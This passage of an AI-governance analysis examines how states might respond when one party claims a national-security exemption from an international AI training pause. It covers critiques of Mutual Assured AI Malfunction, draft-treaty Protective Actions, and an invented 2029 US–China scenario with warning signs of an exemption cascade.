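In March 2025, RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published an early critique of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) that questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires it to attack a rival that has attacked nobody, based on an estimate about software. The critics' main concerns are detection, red lines and escalation.

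When a state openly claims an exemption, its rival knows that a project exists but not how close it is to a dangerous system. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in office messaging software would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A defence ministry would probably guard its secrets better. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose AI inspectors that would examine a project's code on site and report only whether it kept to agreed limits, an idea they call speculative.

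MAIM does not define how advanced a project must be before a rival attacks it, so a claimant could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. A pause helps here because the compute cap is a line that both sides have already accepted. But 100,000 chips would cross it in about eight hours, and no government would bomb a data centre that quickly. Beijing would have to set a second, higher line, and Washington would have reason to test it. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence can work with vague thresholds and imperfect intelligence. A cautious government may stop early if it cannot tell which step will provoke an attack, but one that already expects to be attacked may hurry to finish.

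Escalation is the hardest of the three to answer. A power plant that serves a data centre may also serve a town, and the victim of a cyberattack cannot easily tell whether the attacker intends to stop there. Covert sabotage is less provocative, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that training often goes wrong unpredictably, which hides the attacker's work. That secrecy weakens deterrence, because a ministry that blames bad luck for its failed run has no reason to stop. Ministries may also mistake an ordinary failure for Chinese hacking and retaliate for an attack that never happened. Sabotage may also only delay a rival. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed Iranian centrifuges but did not end Iran's nuclear programme.

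A pause could also give an exempt project time to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre deep underground takes three to five times as long as building a normal one, or three to five years for a site that would take 12 months above ground. They call such projects impractical and suggest that states agree not to attempt them, as the ABM Treaty once limited missile defences. But a determined ministry might finish one during a pause.

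Threats of sabotage could also damage the pause directly. Scher and colleagues note that gathering chips into declared sites makes them easier to disable if a state keeps violating the agreement. They are unsure whether anyone could reliably find a hidden site of 1,000 chips, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A state that feared attack would therefore have reason to scatter its chips among small sites, and its rivals could not tell this from preparation to cheat.

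### Protective Actions under the draft treaty

The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also allows sabotage and military strikes, but only if a party has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The party must use no more force than necessary and, except in an emergency, must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish a statement that identifies the target and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action to change a government or take territory.

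An American exemption could meet the first condition almost automatically, because the treaty presumes that unauthorised training above the cap is aimed at superintelligence. China would not need a vote before acting, since the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. This allows a quick response but leaves the decision to a frightened rival. The council could also choose a milder response, such as extra monitoring or an order to surrender hardware.

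The draft forbids retaliation against a Protective Action that meets its conditions, but this is probably its least reliable provision. A government that has already set aside the training cap for national security is unlikely to accept a missile strike because another article forbids retaliation. The requirement to act publicly also conflicts with covert sabotage, although the draft allows a delay for security. The conditions do make a strike less likely to come as a surprise, and they give Beijing lesser steps to take first, while Washington still has time to reconsider.

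### Suspending duties or withdrawing

On the basis of legal reciprocity, Beijing could suspend some of its own duties until Washington returned to compliance. It could reverse this step, which need not involve training. For example, the longer draft requires parties to update their registers of AI chips at least every 90 days, and Beijing could withhold the part covering its military sites while staying below the cap.

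China could respond to an American exemption by no longer listing its military chips in the register. This would show displeasure without adding a second training project, but it would remove information that reassures other states, and American officials could cite the missing chips as proof that the exemption was wise. If China suspended the training cap itself, it would in effect be copying the exemption.

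Withdrawal is the most public response, but it is one of the least useful for a state that wants to keep up, because the departing state must give up its large chip clusters. A threat to withdraw is therefore hard to believe unless the state also plans to ignore the conditions for leaving.

Notice of withdrawal could still work as a warning, because a state can take it back before it takes effect, as North Korea did in 1993. But other members may use the 12-month notice period to prepare for the end of the pause by hiring researchers and arranging chip supplies, and they may continue these preparations even after the state takes back its notice.

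### Agreeing terms before anyone uses the model

If Washington refuses to stop the training run, Beijing can still bargain over how the finished model is used. The two governments could agree not to deploy any new system until tests show that it obeys its operators, and then list the permitted uses. Research on medicines or clean energy would cause little argument, and they would obviously exclude attacks on nuclear command systems. Work in physics or missile defence would be harder to settle because it could serve both peace and war.

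Such a deal would need checks. Each side could examine what kinds of data the other trained on, looking for large amounts of material on hacking or war games. They could also adapt the idea of the locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without an authorised code, so that a large training run would start only if both governments had given permission.

These checks are poorly suited to an exempt military project, because a government usually claims an exemption to avoid outside control. Permission to train also gives no control over copies of a model that already exists. But accepting the training run in return for limits on its use may be better than staying silent or sabotaging it, especially if the negotiators also fix the project's size and end date. The risk is that a third state sees a claimant rewarded with a negotiated exemption and asks for one too.

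### Four months with two first responses

The following invented scenario uses the council and deadlines in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft and the 90-day chip register from the longer version. Two smaller powers have each decided to claim an exemption if two other states do. The columns differ only in Beijing's response on 6 March.

| 2029 | Beijing asks first | Beijing copies first |
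|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Washington says the Pentagon will train above the cap on 100,000 H100-equivalents, and closes the site to inspectors | The same |
| 6 March | Beijing files a complaint and says it will suspend its duties on 5 July unless Washington accepts limits | Beijing claims the same right and closes its Horinger data centre to inspectors |
| 12 March | Washington has named network defence as its purpose but given no end date. The council orders an inspection | Training starts at Horinger, and Washington calls this proof that it needed the exemption |
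| April | Washington rejects the proposed inspectors. Beijing slows rare-earth exports to American defence suppliers | The two smaller powers claim exemptions |
| 30 May | Every party except the United States files a full chip register | Four parties leave military sites out of their registers |
| June | Shortages reach missile makers, and Washington offers a compute limit, an end date and automated checks | Companies in all four countries ask why they must stay idle |
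| 5 July | One limited exemption remains, and Beijing drops its deadline | Four exemptions are in use, and the pause survives on paper |

If Beijing asks Washington about its exempted project before starting one of its own, the dispute is about Washington's project. Copying lets Washington talk about a Chinese project instead, and gives smaller powers the second claim to an exemption that they were waiting for.

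Waiting would leave China further behind than copying would. If the American cluster trained throughout, it would perform about 3.65 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 5 July whether or not China copied the exemption. Horinger would have performed about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then if China copied it. If China waited instead, it would have trained nothing above the cap, and a promise to limit future runs would not erase what the Pentagon had already built.

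The better branch also depends on Washington caring more about missile parts than about the model. If Washington refused to give way, Beijing would face on 5 July the choice it had avoided in March, and Horinger would need about five months to match the compute already used. Beijing would at least have a council vote in its favour and two smaller powers still complying. Kennedy gained a similar diplomatic advantage in 1961 when he let the Soviet Union resume nuclear testing first.

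### Signs that a cascade has begun

The first counter-claim may not come with an announcement. Governments would have to look for preparations, and each sign below has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A new classified budget for computing | The ministry is paying to run its existing models for more people | The number of chips and the power supply at its sites |
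| AI researchers moving into defence posts | The pause has ended their old jobs, and the ministry needs people to patch networks | Interviews with the researchers about their work |
| Undeclared chip purchases | Smugglers or companies bought the chips without the government's knowledge | Whether the government seizes and declares them |
| Allies asking for equal terms | They want protection or a concession and have no plans to train | Whether they ask for large clusters or for help with defence |
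| Chips moved without the usual 14 days' notice | A flood, fire or security threat forced an emergency transfer | Whether inspectors find the chips where the state says it sent them |

The drafts address some of these problems. The book's draft would let the agency interview former frontier researchers and track where they work, and the longer draft would have inspectors confirm emergency transfers. A classified budget is harder to check, because a government can explain it truthfully without proving that the explanation is true.

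Foreign analysts may also misread ordinary commercial work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as evidence about the United States more broadly. Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic won Pentagon contracts in 2025, so this mistake would be easier to make now. Officials who already believed that the other country was racing would quickly see each sign as confirmation.

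Suppose an official believes there is a 10% chance that a cascade has started, and each sign is twice as likely during a cascade as in ordinary times. One sign raises that estimate to about 18%, and four independent signs raise it to 64%. But the signs are rarely independent, because a ministry that expands its network defences will also need a larger budget, more researchers and more chips. If one such programme explains all four signs, together they are little stronger evidence than one, and an official who counted each separately could recommend an exemption in response to a rival that was only repairing its networks.
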